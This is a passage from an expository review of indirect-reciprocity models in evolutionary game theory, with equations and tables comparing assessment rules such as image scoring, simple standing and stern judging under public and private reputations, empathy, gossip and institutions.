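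Purely grateful players can invade Sasaki and colleagues' mixture because they receive the rewards for passing on help without ever giving up anything to reward others. Adding such players to the original contest of cooperators, defectors and discriminators doesn't help, since the outcome still depends on having enough discriminators. Pal and colleagues found no stable mixture of the combined kind in their simulations and suggest that direct experience displaces it when games are long.

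*Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity* (Dubey and Chakraborty, 2026) models grateful players and discriminators as separate types and leaves out unconditional cooperators. When grateful players face only defectors, they survive only through mutation. If discriminators are also present and mutants keep appearing, all three types can coexist, or discriminators can take over. Discriminators help grateful players who have good labels and refuse to help defectors, so grateful players benefit from their gratitude.

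Two assumptions in their equations make this easier than in the models above. Everyone knows from the start that defectors are bad, so discriminators never help them, even once, and do not need to exceed a threshold. The shares of grateful and well-regarded players within each type are also fixed, so gratitude does not fade as defectors spread. In their simulations of 150 players on a network, gratitude does fade after a refusal, but discriminators still raise the share of grateful players when the whole population is replaced at once each generation. The share is highest when each player has four neighbours, which is enough for helpers to form clusters without exposing them to too many defectors.

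## Does it help to ask why someone refused to help?

Image scoring is fragile because discriminators lose their good labels by refusing to help defectors. Sugden's rule avoids this by also considering the recipient's label. Theorists have since compared many rules of this kind, which differ mainly in how they label people who help recipients with bad labels.

Most of this work assumes public assessment. One observer watches each encounter, and everyone adopts the label he gives the donor. (Some of the rules do much worse when people form their own opinions.)

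### Four ways to judge a donor

An assessment rule is first-order if the donor's new label depends only on what the donor did, and second-order if it also depends on the recipient's label. Image scoring is first-order. The table compares it with the three best-known second-order rules.

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | good | good | good | good |
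| Refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | good | good | bad | bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | bad | good | good | bad |

Simple standing is Sugden's rule. Stern judging is often named after the economist Michihiro Kandori, who wrote about social norms in 1992. All four rules label donors who meet a good recipient in the same way, and together they cover every possible way of labelling donors who meet a bad one.

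### Labels and payoffs under simple standing

*The competition of assessment rules for indirect reciprocity* (Uchida and Sigmund, 2010) gives the equations for the case where everyone knows every label, lives are very long, and each player is donor once and recipient once per round. Intended help fails with probability ε, and observers make no mistakes.

Under simple standing, a donor becomes bad only if he doesn't help a good recipient. Cooperators and discriminators both try to help every good recipient and fail with probability ε, so a share 1 − εh of each type is good, where h is the share of good players in the whole population. Defectors become bad whenever they meet a good recipient, so a share 1 − h of them is good. Therefore

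h = (x + z)(1 − εh) + y(1 − h),

and solving for h gives

h = 1/[1 + ε + (1 − ε)y].

In a population of discriminators with ε = 0.05, 95% have a good label. In a population of defectors, half do, because refusing to help someone with a bad label counts as good.

Cooperators help everyone, and discriminators help the good, so the payoffs per round are

Px = (1 − ε)[b(x + z(1 − εh)) − c]

Py = (1 − ε)b[x + z(1 − h)]

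Pz = (1 − ε)[b(x + z(1 − εh)) − ch].

Subtracting them gives two simple results:

Pz − Px = (1 − ε)c(1 − h)

Pz − Py = (1 − ε)h[(1 − ε)bz − c].

Discriminators do better than cooperators whenever anyone has a bad label, because both types are equally likely to have a good label and discriminators save the cost of helping bad recipients. Discriminators do better than defectors if z is above c/[b(1 − ε)], however many cooperators there are. For b = 4, c = 1 and ε = 0.05, this threshold is 26%.

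Image scoring has the same threshold under these conditions, but it ranks the helpers in the opposite order. The table shows a population of 40% cooperators, 10% defectors and 50% discriminators.

| Type | Good under image scoring | Payoff | Good under simple standing | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 95% | 2.38 | 96% | 2.39 |
| Defector | 0% | 1.52 | 13% | 1.76 |
| Discriminator | 69% | 2.14 | 96% | 2.51 |

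Above the threshold, discriminators earn more than cooperators and defectors and take over the population. Below it, defectors earn the most, but discriminators still earn more than cooperators, so the share of discriminators can rise past the threshold if there are many cooperators. For example, a population of 50% cooperators, 25% defectors and 25% discriminators starts just below the 26% threshold and ends with only discriminators. Without cooperators, any population that starts below the threshold ends with only defectors. The population therefore has two stable end states, all discriminators or all defectors, and no longer has the line of rest points that made image scoring so fragile.

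Once the defectors have gone, mistakes now favour discriminators over cooperators. Without mistakes, the two would drift against each other as before. The effect is weak if mistakes are rare. The ratio of cooperators to discriminators halves every 15 units of time if ε is 0.05, but only every 71 units if ε is 0.01.

Stern judging has the same threshold and the same two end states. Cooperators do worse because they get a bad label for helping someone bad. With b = 4 and c = 1, they disappear almost five times as fast when nearly everyone else is a discriminator.

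### All sixteen second-order rules

A second-order rule assigns one of two labels in each of four situations, so there are sixteen such rules, counting first-order rules as special cases. In 2007, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa used the replicator equation to study cooperators, defectors and discriminators under all sixteen. They found that discriminators are stable under only three, namely simple standing, stern judging (which they called Kandori) and shunning.

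Two comparisons explain this result. Discriminators and defectors behave differently only when the recipient is good. A discriminator can therefore recover the cost of helping only if helping a good recipient earns a good label and refusing one earns a bad label. This requirement fixes the first two rows of the table above, leaving only its four rules. Discriminators and cooperators behave differently only when the recipient is bad. Under image scoring, cooperators gain from helping bad recipients, as before. Under the other three rules, helping them has no advantage over refusing.

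Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, turn this reasoning into a general theorem. They first calculate how much more a player with a good label can expect to earn in the long run than a player with a bad one. Under second-order rules this difference is exactly b if everyone is a discriminator, because a good label brings help once before the next act as donor replaces it. A population is then stable if, in every situation, the prescribed act is the better one after counting both its cost and its effect on the donor's label. Suppose observers assign the wrong label with probability μ and mistake a refusal for help with probability d. For stern judging the condition becomes

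b/c > 1/[(1 − d)(1 − ε)(1 − 2μ)].

With b = 4, c = 1 and ε = μ = 5%, discriminators remain stable even if players can pass off 70% of their refusals as help. The theorem concerns only rare mutants in a population where everyone else behaves alike. Unlike the replicator equation, it doesn't show which mixed populations reach that state.

### Stable need not mean cooperative

Shunning makes discriminators stable but not helpful. Under this rule, a donor who meets a bad recipient becomes bad whether or not he helps, so bad labels spread as they do under image scoring. Only observers' mistakes keep some players good. The following values are for populations of discriminators with ε = 0.05 and μ = 0.01, where the highest possible payoff is 3.

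| Rule | Stable against | Players who are good | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | defectors only | 14% | 0.41 |
| Simple standing | defectors and cooperators | 94% | 2.69 |
| Stern judging | defectors and cooperators | 94% | 2.69 |
| Shunning | defectors and cooperators | 14% | 0.41 |

Neither cooperators nor defectors can invade the discriminators who practise shunning, although these help each other only about one time in seven.

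### The leading eight

In 2004, Ohtsuki and Iwasa had searched a larger set of rules, in which a donor's new label could also depend on his old one. This makes a rule third-order. There are then eight situations to assess and 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules. A donor's decision could also depend on both players' labels, which gives 16 ways to behave and 4,096 combinations of assessment rule and behavior. Ohtsuki and Iwasa looked for combinations that keep nearly everyone helping when mistakes are rare and that no rare mutant with another way of behaving can invade. Eight assessment rules passed, and theorists call them the leading eight.

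In a second paper, in 2006, Ohtsuki and Iwasa examined why these eight succeed. Glynatsi and colleagues summarise what they have in common in four principles:

- Good players help good recipients and stay good.
- Anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- A good player may refuse a bad recipient and stay good.
- A bad player can become good again by helping a good recipient.

These principles settle five of the eight situations. The other three are a good player helping a bad one, a bad player helping a bad one, and a bad player refusing to help a bad one. Each of these can be labelled good or bad, which gives 2³ = 8 rules. Simple standing and stern judging are the only second-order rules among them. Image scoring and shunning break the third principle.

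The leading eight need only b > c if mistakes are rare enough. Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*, found that sixteen more rules also sustain full cooperation if b > 2c. Under these "secondary sixteen", a bad player refuses even a good recipient and becomes good again by doing so. A player who wrongly refuses someone therefore saves c twice, first when he refuses and again while he is bad, but loses b only once, so b must be more than twice c.

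Murase and Hilbe also allow rules that assign a label with some probability. Suppose that, under one of the secondary sixteen, a bad player's refusal restores his good label only half the time. He then stays bad for twice as long on average, and b only has to exceed 1.5c. But someone who failed to help by accident also stays bad for twice as long. Murase and Hilbe call this a trade-off between stability and robustness to errors. They find that a community can recover from errors faster if observers also update the recipient's label, for instance by labelling a player good when he is refused help.

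In all these studies, the mutants behave differently but accept the community's labels. Sigmund (2011) points out in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity* that this leaves open whether people who judge by a different rule could invade. One dissenter has no influence on public labels, so a test needs players who apply different rules in the same population.

### Rules in competition

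Uchida and Sigmund ran this test with the full replicator equation. Their population contains cooperators, defectors and discriminators who each judge by simple standing, stern judging or image scoring. Everyone sees every act, so people can disagree about a reputation only if they use different rules.

Simple standing and stern judging differ only in how they judge donors who help bad recipients. Without cooperators, nobody helps a bad recipient on purpose, so the two kinds of discriminator assign the same labels and earn the same payoff, and the ratio of their frequencies stays constant. Their combined frequency must exceed the usual threshold, c/[b(1 − ε)], for them to defeat defectors.

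The difference between the standing and stern rules matters as long as there are cooperators. A cooperator who helps a defector keeps a good reputation with standing players but gets a bad one with stern players. Stern players therefore help less often and save the cost of helping. They are also more likely to receive help from standing players than to give it to them. Uchida and Sigmund show that stern players earn more than standing players if the two are equally common.

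This advantage depends on the mix of players. When a stern player refuses to help someone whom standing players consider good, he loses his good reputation with them, just as a discriminator does under image scoring. By Uchida and Sigmund's formula, a few stern players among many standing players do better than them only if the ratio of cooperators to standing players exceeds b/c − 1, which is 3 when b = 4 and c = 1. Stern judging therefore has trouble replacing a milder rule that is already established.

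In any case, neither rule wins. Standing players always earn more than cooperators, so the cooperators die out. Players using the two rules disagree only about acts that disappear with the cooperators. The population ends either with defectors only or with a stable mixture of both rules, in which everyone gives the same labels.

Image scorers fare worse, and persist only in populations where nobody helps. Both cooperators and stern players can invade a population of image scorers. In a population of only image scorers and defectors, mistakes eventually give everyone a bad reputation and nobody helps. All such mixtures are rest points, and those with less than 26% image scorers (for b = 4, c = 1 and ε = 0.05) resist invasion by the other types.

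### Leaving the label alone

Under all the rules so far, discriminators must cross a large threshold, because good labels carry too little information in a population of defectors. Under simple standing and stern judging, defectors get good labels by refusing to help each other, so discriminators waste help on them. Under image scoring and shunning, discriminators get bad labels by refusing to help defectors.

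*The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* proposes a solution called staying. If the recipient is good, the observer judges the donor as under image scoring. If the recipient is bad, the observer makes no judgment and the donor keeps his old label. Defectors then can't improve their labels by refusing each other, and discriminators don't lose their good labels by refusing defectors.

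A good label also lasts longer. It survives until the donor next meets a good recipient, which takes 1/h turns on average, so an act of help can bring a return many times over. With both kinds of mistake, *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* finds that discriminators take over from defectors if their share exceeds a threshold, which works out at

z = cμ/[(b − c)(1 − ε)(1 − 2μ)].

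Under the other four rules, the threshold is c/[b(1 − ε)(1 − 2μ)]. If both kinds of mistake happen 1% of the time and b is only 1.5c, discriminators need about 2% of the population to spread under staying and about two thirds under the others. With b = 4c, the figures are 0.3% and 26%. If observers never err, discriminators can spread from any share under staying. They also do better than cooperators, who lose payoff by helping bad recipients and gain nothing in return. These results come from the full replicator equation for the three types.

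The low threshold depends heavily on assuming that players live for infinitely many rounds. Near the threshold in the first example, about 3% of players are good, so a donor meets a good recipient about once in 33 turns. A defector who started with a good label would keep it for about that long, and most would never lose it in a life of ten rounds. Like Tit For Tat, Staying can spread from a handful of players if games are long enough.

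One of the leading eight, a third-order rule, leads to exactly the same labels as staying, because donors who meet a bad recipient get their old label back. But the third-order rule requires observers to watch the encounter and remember the donor's label, while under staying they can stop paying attention as soon as they see that the recipient is bad.

### When the observer doesn't know the recipient

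Second-order rules require the observer to know the recipient's label, which image scoring does not. Earlier models allowed for donors who didn't know the label, but assumed that observers always did. In *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, Nakamura and Masuda (2011) let both know that label only with probability q. An assessment rule must then also specify how to label donors who help or refuse a recipient whose label is unknown, which makes 64 possible rules. Nakamura and Masuda paired each rule with each of the eight ways to treat good, bad and unknown recipients, and tested each pair against rare mutants, but did not follow the population's dynamics.

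Cooperation is stable under seven of the rules, and in every case donors help good and unknown recipients and refuse bad ones. If donor and observer either both know the recipient's label or both don't, three rules keep cooperation stable: simple standing, stern judging and shunning, each with the addition that helping a stranger is good and refusing one is bad. Discriminators are stable if q is above roughly c/b, the same condition as in image scoring.

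Shunning even works better when players sometimes don't know each other's labels. If everyone knows every label, intended help never fails and observers err 1% of the time, only half the players are good under this rule. The share rises to 92% if neither the donor nor the observer knows the recipient's label in one encounter out of ten, because a bad player can then become good again by helping someone whose label is unknown.

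If donor and observer know the label independently of each other, three more trusting rules also work. These rules treat both helping and refusing a stranger as good, and they produce a relatively high level of cooperation but require more information. A donor who doesn't know the recipient is tempted to refuse, because he loses his good label only if the observer knows that the recipient is good. Losing it matters only if the next donor knows his label. Helping strangers is therefore worthwhile only if q²b > c, so for b = 4c, q must exceed 50% instead of 25%.

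### More than two labels

Observers can excuse a justified refusal by asking about the recipient or, as in tolerant scoring, by not condemning anyone for a single act. Tanabe, Suzuki and Masuda (2018), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Trinary Reputations*, added a neutral label between good and bad. In the simplest version, a good judgment moves a player up one step and a bad one moves the player down one. They searched all 64 second-order rules and eight ways of behaving, and tested whether populations with one or two types of player could resist rare mutants. With three labels, even image scoring can stabilise cooperation under mild conditions, so its failure is partly due to the two-label scale.

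### Judging people who act in groups

In a group, a donor may face good and bad people at once. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies three-player games in which each player can pay 1 into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by R and shared equally among all three, whether or not they paid. Labels are public, and a donor's new label may depend on their current label and on how many of the other two players are labelled good.

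Wei and colleagues tested every combination of assessment rule and behaviour against rare mutants, with a 2% rate for each kind of mistake. For R = 2 they found 656 stable combinations with some cooperation. For R = 1.1 only 128 remained, and these still earned more than 90% of the highest possible payoff. All 128 share a principle they summarise as "all good, help; one bad, halt". Everyone should contribute if both partners are good, but a good player may withhold his contribution without blame if exactly one partner is bad.

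Players should stop contributing even when only one of their two partners is bad. A rare defector in a cooperative population nearly always has two good partners, each of whom sees one good and one bad player. If they contributed anyway, the defector would never suffer. Groups with two bad players are so rare that it hardly matters how people judge behaviour in them, which is why the rules can differ so much. In two-player games, the principle reduces to the leading eight.

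Labels also evolve differently in groups. In two-player games, the share of good players settles at the same value wherever it starts, for any given rule and behaviour. With three players, it can settle at either of two values under 12 of the 128 combinations of rule and behaviour. In these cases, a bad player can hardly regain a good label unless good players are common. If the share of good players falls below a tipping point, nearly everyone ends up bad and cooperation collapses, even though nobody has changed strategy. This happens only if observers wrongly condemn people much more often than they wrongly approve of them. Stability against rare mutants therefore does not guarantee cooperation in groups. Wei and colleagues did not model labels and the shares of the types changing together.

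### Stereotyping by strategy

People sometimes judge others by their group's reputation instead of their individual one. *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this in two-player games with third-order rules. When a rare mutant meets a resident, with probability ν he ignores the resident's own label and instead treats the resident as good with a probability equal to the share of residents who are good.

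With b = 1.5, c = 1 and 2% mistakes of each kind, the number of stable cooperative combinations rises from 25 without stereotyping to 44 at ν = 0.2 and 60 at ν = 1. Eight of the new combinations cooperate about as much as the leading eight. They use the same assessment rules but differ in what a bad player does when he meets another bad player. Under simple standing and stern judging, for example, he helps in the new combinations but refuses in the leading eight. Without stereotyping, the corresponding member of the leading eight could invade, because its bad players save c by refusing to help each other. By Wei and colleagues' approximate formulas, stereotyping in about 3% of decisions is enough to prevent this under simple standing, and in about 4% under stern judging.

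We can learn little from these results about communities where stereotyping is common, because only the mutants do it. Mutants who ignore individual labels sometimes help bad players and refuse good ones. Residents never make these errors, so the mutants are easier to resist. Stereotyping doesn't affect defectors, who help nobody anyway, so it gives no added protection against them. Wei and colleagues tested only rare mutants here as well, so they don't show whether stereotyping would make it easier or harder for discriminators to get established.

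## What happens when people disagree about who is good?

The rules in the previous section worked because everyone adopted one observer's judgment. Under private assessment, each player keeps his own list of who is good. Two players can follow the same rule and still disagree, because they saw different acts or one of them made a mistake. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested the leading eight under these conditions in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, and their result prompted much of the later work. When players sometimes misperceive what others do, most of the eight rules are no longer stable, and those that still spread cannot sustain full cooperation.

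### How two players come to condemn each other

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Carl all use stern judging and start with a good opinion of one another. Carl helps Ann, but Ben mistakes this for a refusal, so he alone now considers Carl bad. When Ben next has a chance to help Carl, he refuses. Ann and Carl see him refuse someone they consider good, so they both consider him bad. If Ann then helps Carl, Ben considers her bad for helping someone bad. Ann and Ben then consider each other bad, though both have followed the rule. The example, up to Ben's refusal, comes from *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023).

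Under simple standing, Ann would still condemn Ben, but Ben would not condemn Ann, because anyone who helps counts as good under that rule. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* finds that the leading eight recover from a single disagreement at different speeds, depending mainly on how they judge a good player who helps a bad one.

Observers make a perception error when they confuse help with refusal, and an assessment error when they see an act correctly but give it the wrong label. According to *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025), the two errors have similar effects when nearly everyone is good.

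### The share of good players if opinions were independent

Private assessment makes the mathematics much harder. With 100 players, public assessment needs 100 labels, but private assessment needs 10,000, one for each player's opinion of each player. Sigmund gives a shortcut for a population of only discriminators. It treats the opinions of any two players as independent and uses h for the probability that a randomly chosen player considers another one good.

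A donor considers the recipient good with probability h, and intended help fails with probability ε, so he helps with probability (1 − ε)h. An observer then judges him. Under image scoring, the observer approves if and only if the donor helped, so

h = (1 − ε)h,

which is possible only if h = 0. The outcome is the same as under public assessment, because the recipient's label plays no part.

Under simple standing, the observer approves of all help, and also approves of a refusal if he himself considers the recipient bad. This gives

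h = (1 − ε)h + [1 − (1 − ε)h](1 − h).

Multiplying out gives (1 − ε)h² − 2h + 1 = 0, whose solution between 0 and 1 is h = 1/(1 + √ε).

Under stern judging, the observer approves of help only if he considers the recipient good, so the first term gets another factor h:

h = (1 − ε)h² + [1 − (1 − ε)h](1 − h).

This rearranges to (2h − 1)[(1 − ε)h − 1] = 0. The second bracket is never zero when h is between 0 and 1, so h = 1/2 whatever the error rate.

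| Rule | Good under public assessment (ε = 0.05) | Good under private assessment (ε = 0.05) | Good under private assessment (ε = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple standing | 95% | 82% | 91% |
| Stern judging | 95% | 50% | 50% |

Stern judges therefore do no better than players who toss a coin to decide whether to help. Sigmund reports that Satoshi Uchida found the same in simulations. When players missed even a few of one another's acts, stern judges ended up with random opinions, whereas most players who used simple standing still agreed.

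### Opinions are not independent

Two people who watch the same act tend to reach the same verdict, so their opinions of the donor are correlated. In the extreme case where everybody sees every act and the only mistakes are failures to help, players who start in agreement never disagree, and 95% of them are good under simple standing, rather than 82%. Sigmund notes that the assumption of independent opinions is false but nearly holds when few players see each act.

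Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, replaced the assumption with a calculation of the whole distribution of opinions. In their model, everyone sees every act, but each observer independently assigns the wrong label with probability μ. The model tracks the share p of the population who consider each player good.

Under stern judging, when a share p of the population considers a recipient good, a donor who helps him is considered good by a share μ + (1 − 2μ)p, and a donor who refuses by 1 minus that share. In both cases, the donor's share is 1 − 2μ times as far from one half as the recipient's. With μ = 0.05, this distance shrinks by a tenth each time one judgment builds on another, so less than half of it remains after seven steps. Eventually, half the population considers any given player good and the other half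 considers him bad.

Under simple standing, a share 1 − μ of people consider a donor good after he helps, whatever they think of the recipient. Each act of help therefore removes earlier disagreement about the donor. If he refuses, the share is 1 − μ − (1 − 2μ)p, where p is the share who consider the recipient good, so it is low when p is high. With μ = 0.05 and no other mistakes, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's formulas give the following groups.

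| Share of the population who consider the player good | Share of players in this position |
|---|---|
| 95% | 90.2% |
| 9.5% | 4.5% |
| 86% | 4.1% |
| Other values | 1.2% |

The second group consists of players who refused someone popular because they were among the few who thought he was bad. The third consists of players who refused someone in the second group. On average, a player considers 90% of others good, compared with 95% under public assessment. Treating opinions as independent would give 81%, which overstates the drop when everybody watches the same acts.

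Image scoring does better here than in Sigmund's calculation. Half the players are considered good by 95% of the population and the other half by 5%, so the average is 50% instead of zero. Observers sometimes mistakenly approve of a refusal, which gives discriminators someone to help again.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) found that only three of the sixteen second-order rules can resist invasion by the others when everyone acts on their own opinions. One labels everyone bad and is always stable. Shunning is stable only under narrow conditions and produces hardly any help. Simple standing is stable only if b/c lies between two limits, and it then keeps a share of about 1 − 2μ of players helping. With μ = 0.1, it is stable at b = 3c, but image scoring can invade at b = 1.1c, and a rule that labels everyone good can invade at b = 20c. The stable range of b/c widens as errors become rarer. Stern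 judging is never stable, because stern judges have the same opinion of defectors as of one another.

Hilbe and colleagues had found that simple standing fails too. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute their different result to the test, since Hilbe and colleagues simulated chance takeovers in finite populations. But Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's test leaves out true unconditional cooperators, because even players who try to label everyone good mislabel some people and refuse to help them. According to the formulas for μ = 0.05, a cooperator who ignores labels can invade simple standing once b is more than about 2c, because he never loses his good reputation by refusing to help someone others consider good.

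### Agreement in the replicator equation

To see what such cooperators do, we need all three types. Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin (2019), in *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation*, wrote the replicator equation for private opinions. Each observer judges a donor by a different, randomly chosen act, so two observers can disagree even if neither makes a mistake. Let hx, hy and hz be the probabilities that a random player considers a cooperator, a defector or a discriminator good, and let h = x·hx + y·hy + z·hz be the average. The new quantity is the probability that two random players both consider the same person good,

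h₂ = x·hx² + y·hy² + z·hz².

The squares appear because the two players' opinions of a person of a given type are based on different acts and so are independent. They disagree with probability 2(h − h₂) and agree with probability 1 − 2(h − h₂).

Leave out observers' mistakes for simplicity. Under simple standing,

hx = 1 − εh, hy = 1 − h, hz = (1 − ε)h₂ + 1 − h.

The last formula has two parts. An observer who considers the recipient bad, with probability 1 − h, approves of anything the discriminator does. An observer who considers the recipient good approves only if the discriminator helps, which requires that he also considers the recipient good and that his help succeeds. Agreement enters only the discriminators' formula, because the other two types act without looking at labels. The payoffs per round are

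Px = (1 − ε)[b(x + z·hx) − c]

Py = (1 − ε)b(x + z·hy)

Pz = (1 − ε)[b(x + z·hz) − ch],

and the shares change as before, with dx/dt = x(Px − P̄) and so on. Subtracting gives

Pz − Px = (1 − ε)[c(1 − h) − (1 − ε)bz(h − h₂)]

Pz − Py = (1 − ε)[(1 − ε)bz·h₂ − ch].

Discriminators still save c whenever they meet someone they consider bad, but they now lose help from players who consider that person good. If everyone agrees, h₂ equals h, the loss disappears, and the model reduces to public assessment.

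Let A = h₂/h be the probability that another player also considers someone good, given that one player does. Discriminators do better than defectors if z is above c/[b(1 − ε)A] under simple standing, or above c/[b(1 − ε)(2A − 1)] under stern judging. Disagreement lowers the denominator twice as much under stern judging, because a discriminator loses their good reputation both by refusing to help someone the observer considers good and by helping someone the observer considers bad. With b = 4, c = 1 and very rare mistakes, the threshold is 25% under both rules if everybody agrees. If A is 80%, it is 31% under simple standing and 42% under stern judging. If A is one half, discriminators never do better than defectors under stern judging.

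The table shows the payoffs in a population used earlier (40% cooperators, 10% defectors and 50% discriminators), with b = 4, c = 1 and ε = 0.05.

| Type | Simple standing, public | Simple standing, private | Stern judging, public | Stern judging, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.05 | 1.52 |
| Defector | 1.76 | 1.83 | 1.88 | 2.47 |
| Discriminator | 2.51 | 2.39 | 2.57 | 2.00 |

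Under stern judging with private reputations, half the population considers any given player good. The type that gives least therefore earns most, and defectors take over.

Under private simple standing, discriminators lose almost all their advantage over cooperators. The population ends as a mixture, here 72% cooperators and 28% discriminators, instead of discriminators alone. Nearly everybody helps, but both types earn about 2.80 per round, only 0.01 more than a defector would, so a small loss of discriminators lets defectors spread. Radzvilavicius and colleagues also note that this mixture lies close to the region from which defectors take over.

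The equations assume that opinions settle before the shares of the types change noticeably, and that they always settle at the same values for a given mix of types. Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024), in *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity*, proved the second assumption for image scoring, simple standing, stern judging, shunning and staying, under both public and private assessment. Staying also has an unstable rest point at which nobody is good. The proof applies to large populations in which opinions change continuously. It covers only encounters between two players, so it doesn't conflict with the three-player games in which the share of good players can settle at two different values.

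### Judging through the donor's eyes

Ann condemned Ben because she judged his refusal by her own opinion of Carl. She would have approved if she had judged it by Ben's opinion of Carl. Radzvilavicius and colleagues call this empathy. In their model, observers use the donor's opinion of the recipient with probability E and their own otherwise. In the threshold formulas, A becomes A + E(1 − A), which closes a fraction E of the gap to full agreement. If E = 1, the equations are the same as under public assessment, though players still hold different opinions.

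With b = 5, c = 1 and 2% of each kind of mistake, stern judges without empathy cannot sustain cooperation. According to the equations, discriminators can resist defectors once empathy (E) exceeds about 11%. More empathy also lets cooperation develop from more starting mixtures of strategies. In simulations of 100 players under stern judging, the share of helpful acts rose from near zero to near one as E went from 0 to 1. Without empathy, image scoring produced the most cooperation of the four rules, but under public assessment it produces less than stern judging and simple standing.

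Radzvilavicius and colleagues then let empathy spread by imitation in a population of discriminators. Under stern judging and the same parameters, their formula gives two critical values of E, 27% and 73%. A population that starts above 27% moves to 73%, where players consider 93% of others good. In a population that starts below 27%, empathy disappears and defectors then take over. If b is less than about 3.4c, empathy disappears whatever its starting value.

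Under simple standing, the outcome is worse in the long run. Empathy settles at an intermediate level, but cooperators then invade, which lowers the level of empathy that selection favors. This continues until empathy disappears and only the fragile mixture remains.

Empathy also needs information that observers may not have. Radzvilavicius and two colleagues later acknowledged that people can be wrong about what others think, and that a donor who wants to avoid helping could pretend to have a bad opinion of everyone he meets.

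### Gossip

People can also remove disagreements by talking. By 2018, Hilbe's team had some numerical evidence that communication raises cooperation, according to *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018). In 2024, Kawakatsu and colleagues published a detailed model of gossip in which cooperation requires gossip of a minimum length. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) describes gossip of this kind. Players first form private opinions, and then in each of T rounds a randomly chosen player adopts another player's opinion. Assessment is private if there are no rounds and becomes public as the number of rounds grows without limit.

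Two players who disagree about somebody come to agree if one copies the other, which happens with probability 2/[N(N − 1)] per round in a group of N. Copying from third parties changes which pairs disagree but not, on average, how many. After T rounds, the probability of disagreement is therefore about e^(−2T/N²) times its initial value, while the average opinion h stays the same.

Gossiping for T rounds in a group of N players therefore has the same effect on reputations and payoffs as empathy with E = 1 − e^(−2T/N²). In a group of 100 stern judges, about 600 rounds, or six per player, have the same effect as the 11% empathy that discriminators needed to resist defectors. In a group of 1,000, this would take about 60 rounds per player, because a random chat is less likely to settle any particular disagreement in a larger group.

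Wider gossip has drawbacks as well as benefits. In *Gossip Agents* (2026), artificial agents learn how to behave from rewards that depend on their reputations. They form private opinions from what they see nearby, then average them with their neighbours' opinions in a changing network. Agents that broadcast opinions to the whole population earned the most and punished most accurately, but their rewards were less equal and they improved more slowly early in training. Agents that shared opinions only with neighbours kept most of the benefits and avoided most of the drawbacks. All the agents report their opinions honestly, and the conclusion lists strategic and noisy gossip as a next step.

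### Groups that share opinions

News often spreads well within a community but poorly between communities. In *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022) divided a population into K groups. Members of a group agree about who is good, but each group judges independently. With one group, assessment is public, and with a very large number of groups, it is effectively private.

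Under stern judging, dividing the population into just two groups does much damage. If b = 2, c = 1 and both error rates are 2%, players in a single group consider 96% of others good. With two equal groups, they consider 97% of their own group good but only 47% of the other, or 72% on average. By Kessinger and colleagues' condition, discriminators resist defectors only if this average is above 67%. With three equal groups it is 65%, and defectors can invade. Division does much less harm under simple standing. Cooperators invade the discriminators and form a mixture with them when there are five or more groups, but the amount of help hardly changes. Under any rule that considers the recipient's label, division does less harm to players who mostly interact within their own group.

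Kessinger and colleagues also let players move to groups that do better. If both groups use the same rule, the larger one usually absorbs the smaller, because its members more often meet people who share their opinions. If the rules differ, a smaller group can win. When two equal groups meet, group 1 grows if

(b − c)(g₁₁ − g₂₂) + (b + c)(g₁₂ − g₂₁) > 0,

where g₁₂ is the share of group 1 whom group 2 considers good, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The first part compares how well each group's members treat one another, and the second compares how they treat outsiders. Let group 1 use stern judging and group 2 simple standing. Each considers 96% of its own members good. But group 2 considers 83% of group 1 good, while group 1 considers only 75% of group 2 good. Stern judges thus receive more help from outside than they give.

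Stern judging beats the other three rules from a minority position in nearly every case that Kessinger and colleagues examined, as long as the members of each group share their opinions of who is good. If they share only a rule and judge privately, stern judging does badly and simple standing usually wins.

### A public list of good people

A community can also appoint people to judge reputations for everyone. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) models an institution whose members each form an opinion of a player and then publish a joint verdict. A tolerant institution calls a player good if at least one member thinks so, and a strict one only if all do.

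The best institution depends on the rule its members use. With two members, b = 5, c = 1 and error rates of 2%, a strict institution works best under simple standing and stern judging. Under image scoring and shunning, a tolerant institution can make cooperation stable but a strict one cannot. These last two rules normally fail because one bad label leads to others, and a tolerant institution labels a player bad only if both members agree. Similarly, Berger and Grüne's tolerant discriminators refuse help only after seeing two refusals.

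In simulations with 50 players, an institution of suitable strictness produced high cooperation under all four rules. Two members were typically enough to get nearly all the benefit, but an institution with one member never performed best. Under simple standing, a strict institution did better than private judgement with empathy.

Radzvilavicius and colleagues let players choose between their own opinions and the institution's published list. Reliance on the list can spread by imitation, because players who use it disagree less often and earn more. The model doesn't address favouritism or bribery, because the institution's members have no interests of their own.

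### Allowing for mistakes

The remedies so far bring opinions closer together. Another approach makes each opinion more accurate by having people account for the fact that they and others make mistakes. In Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay's *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases* (2024), observers use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a donor is good, given what they saw, and call him good with that probability.

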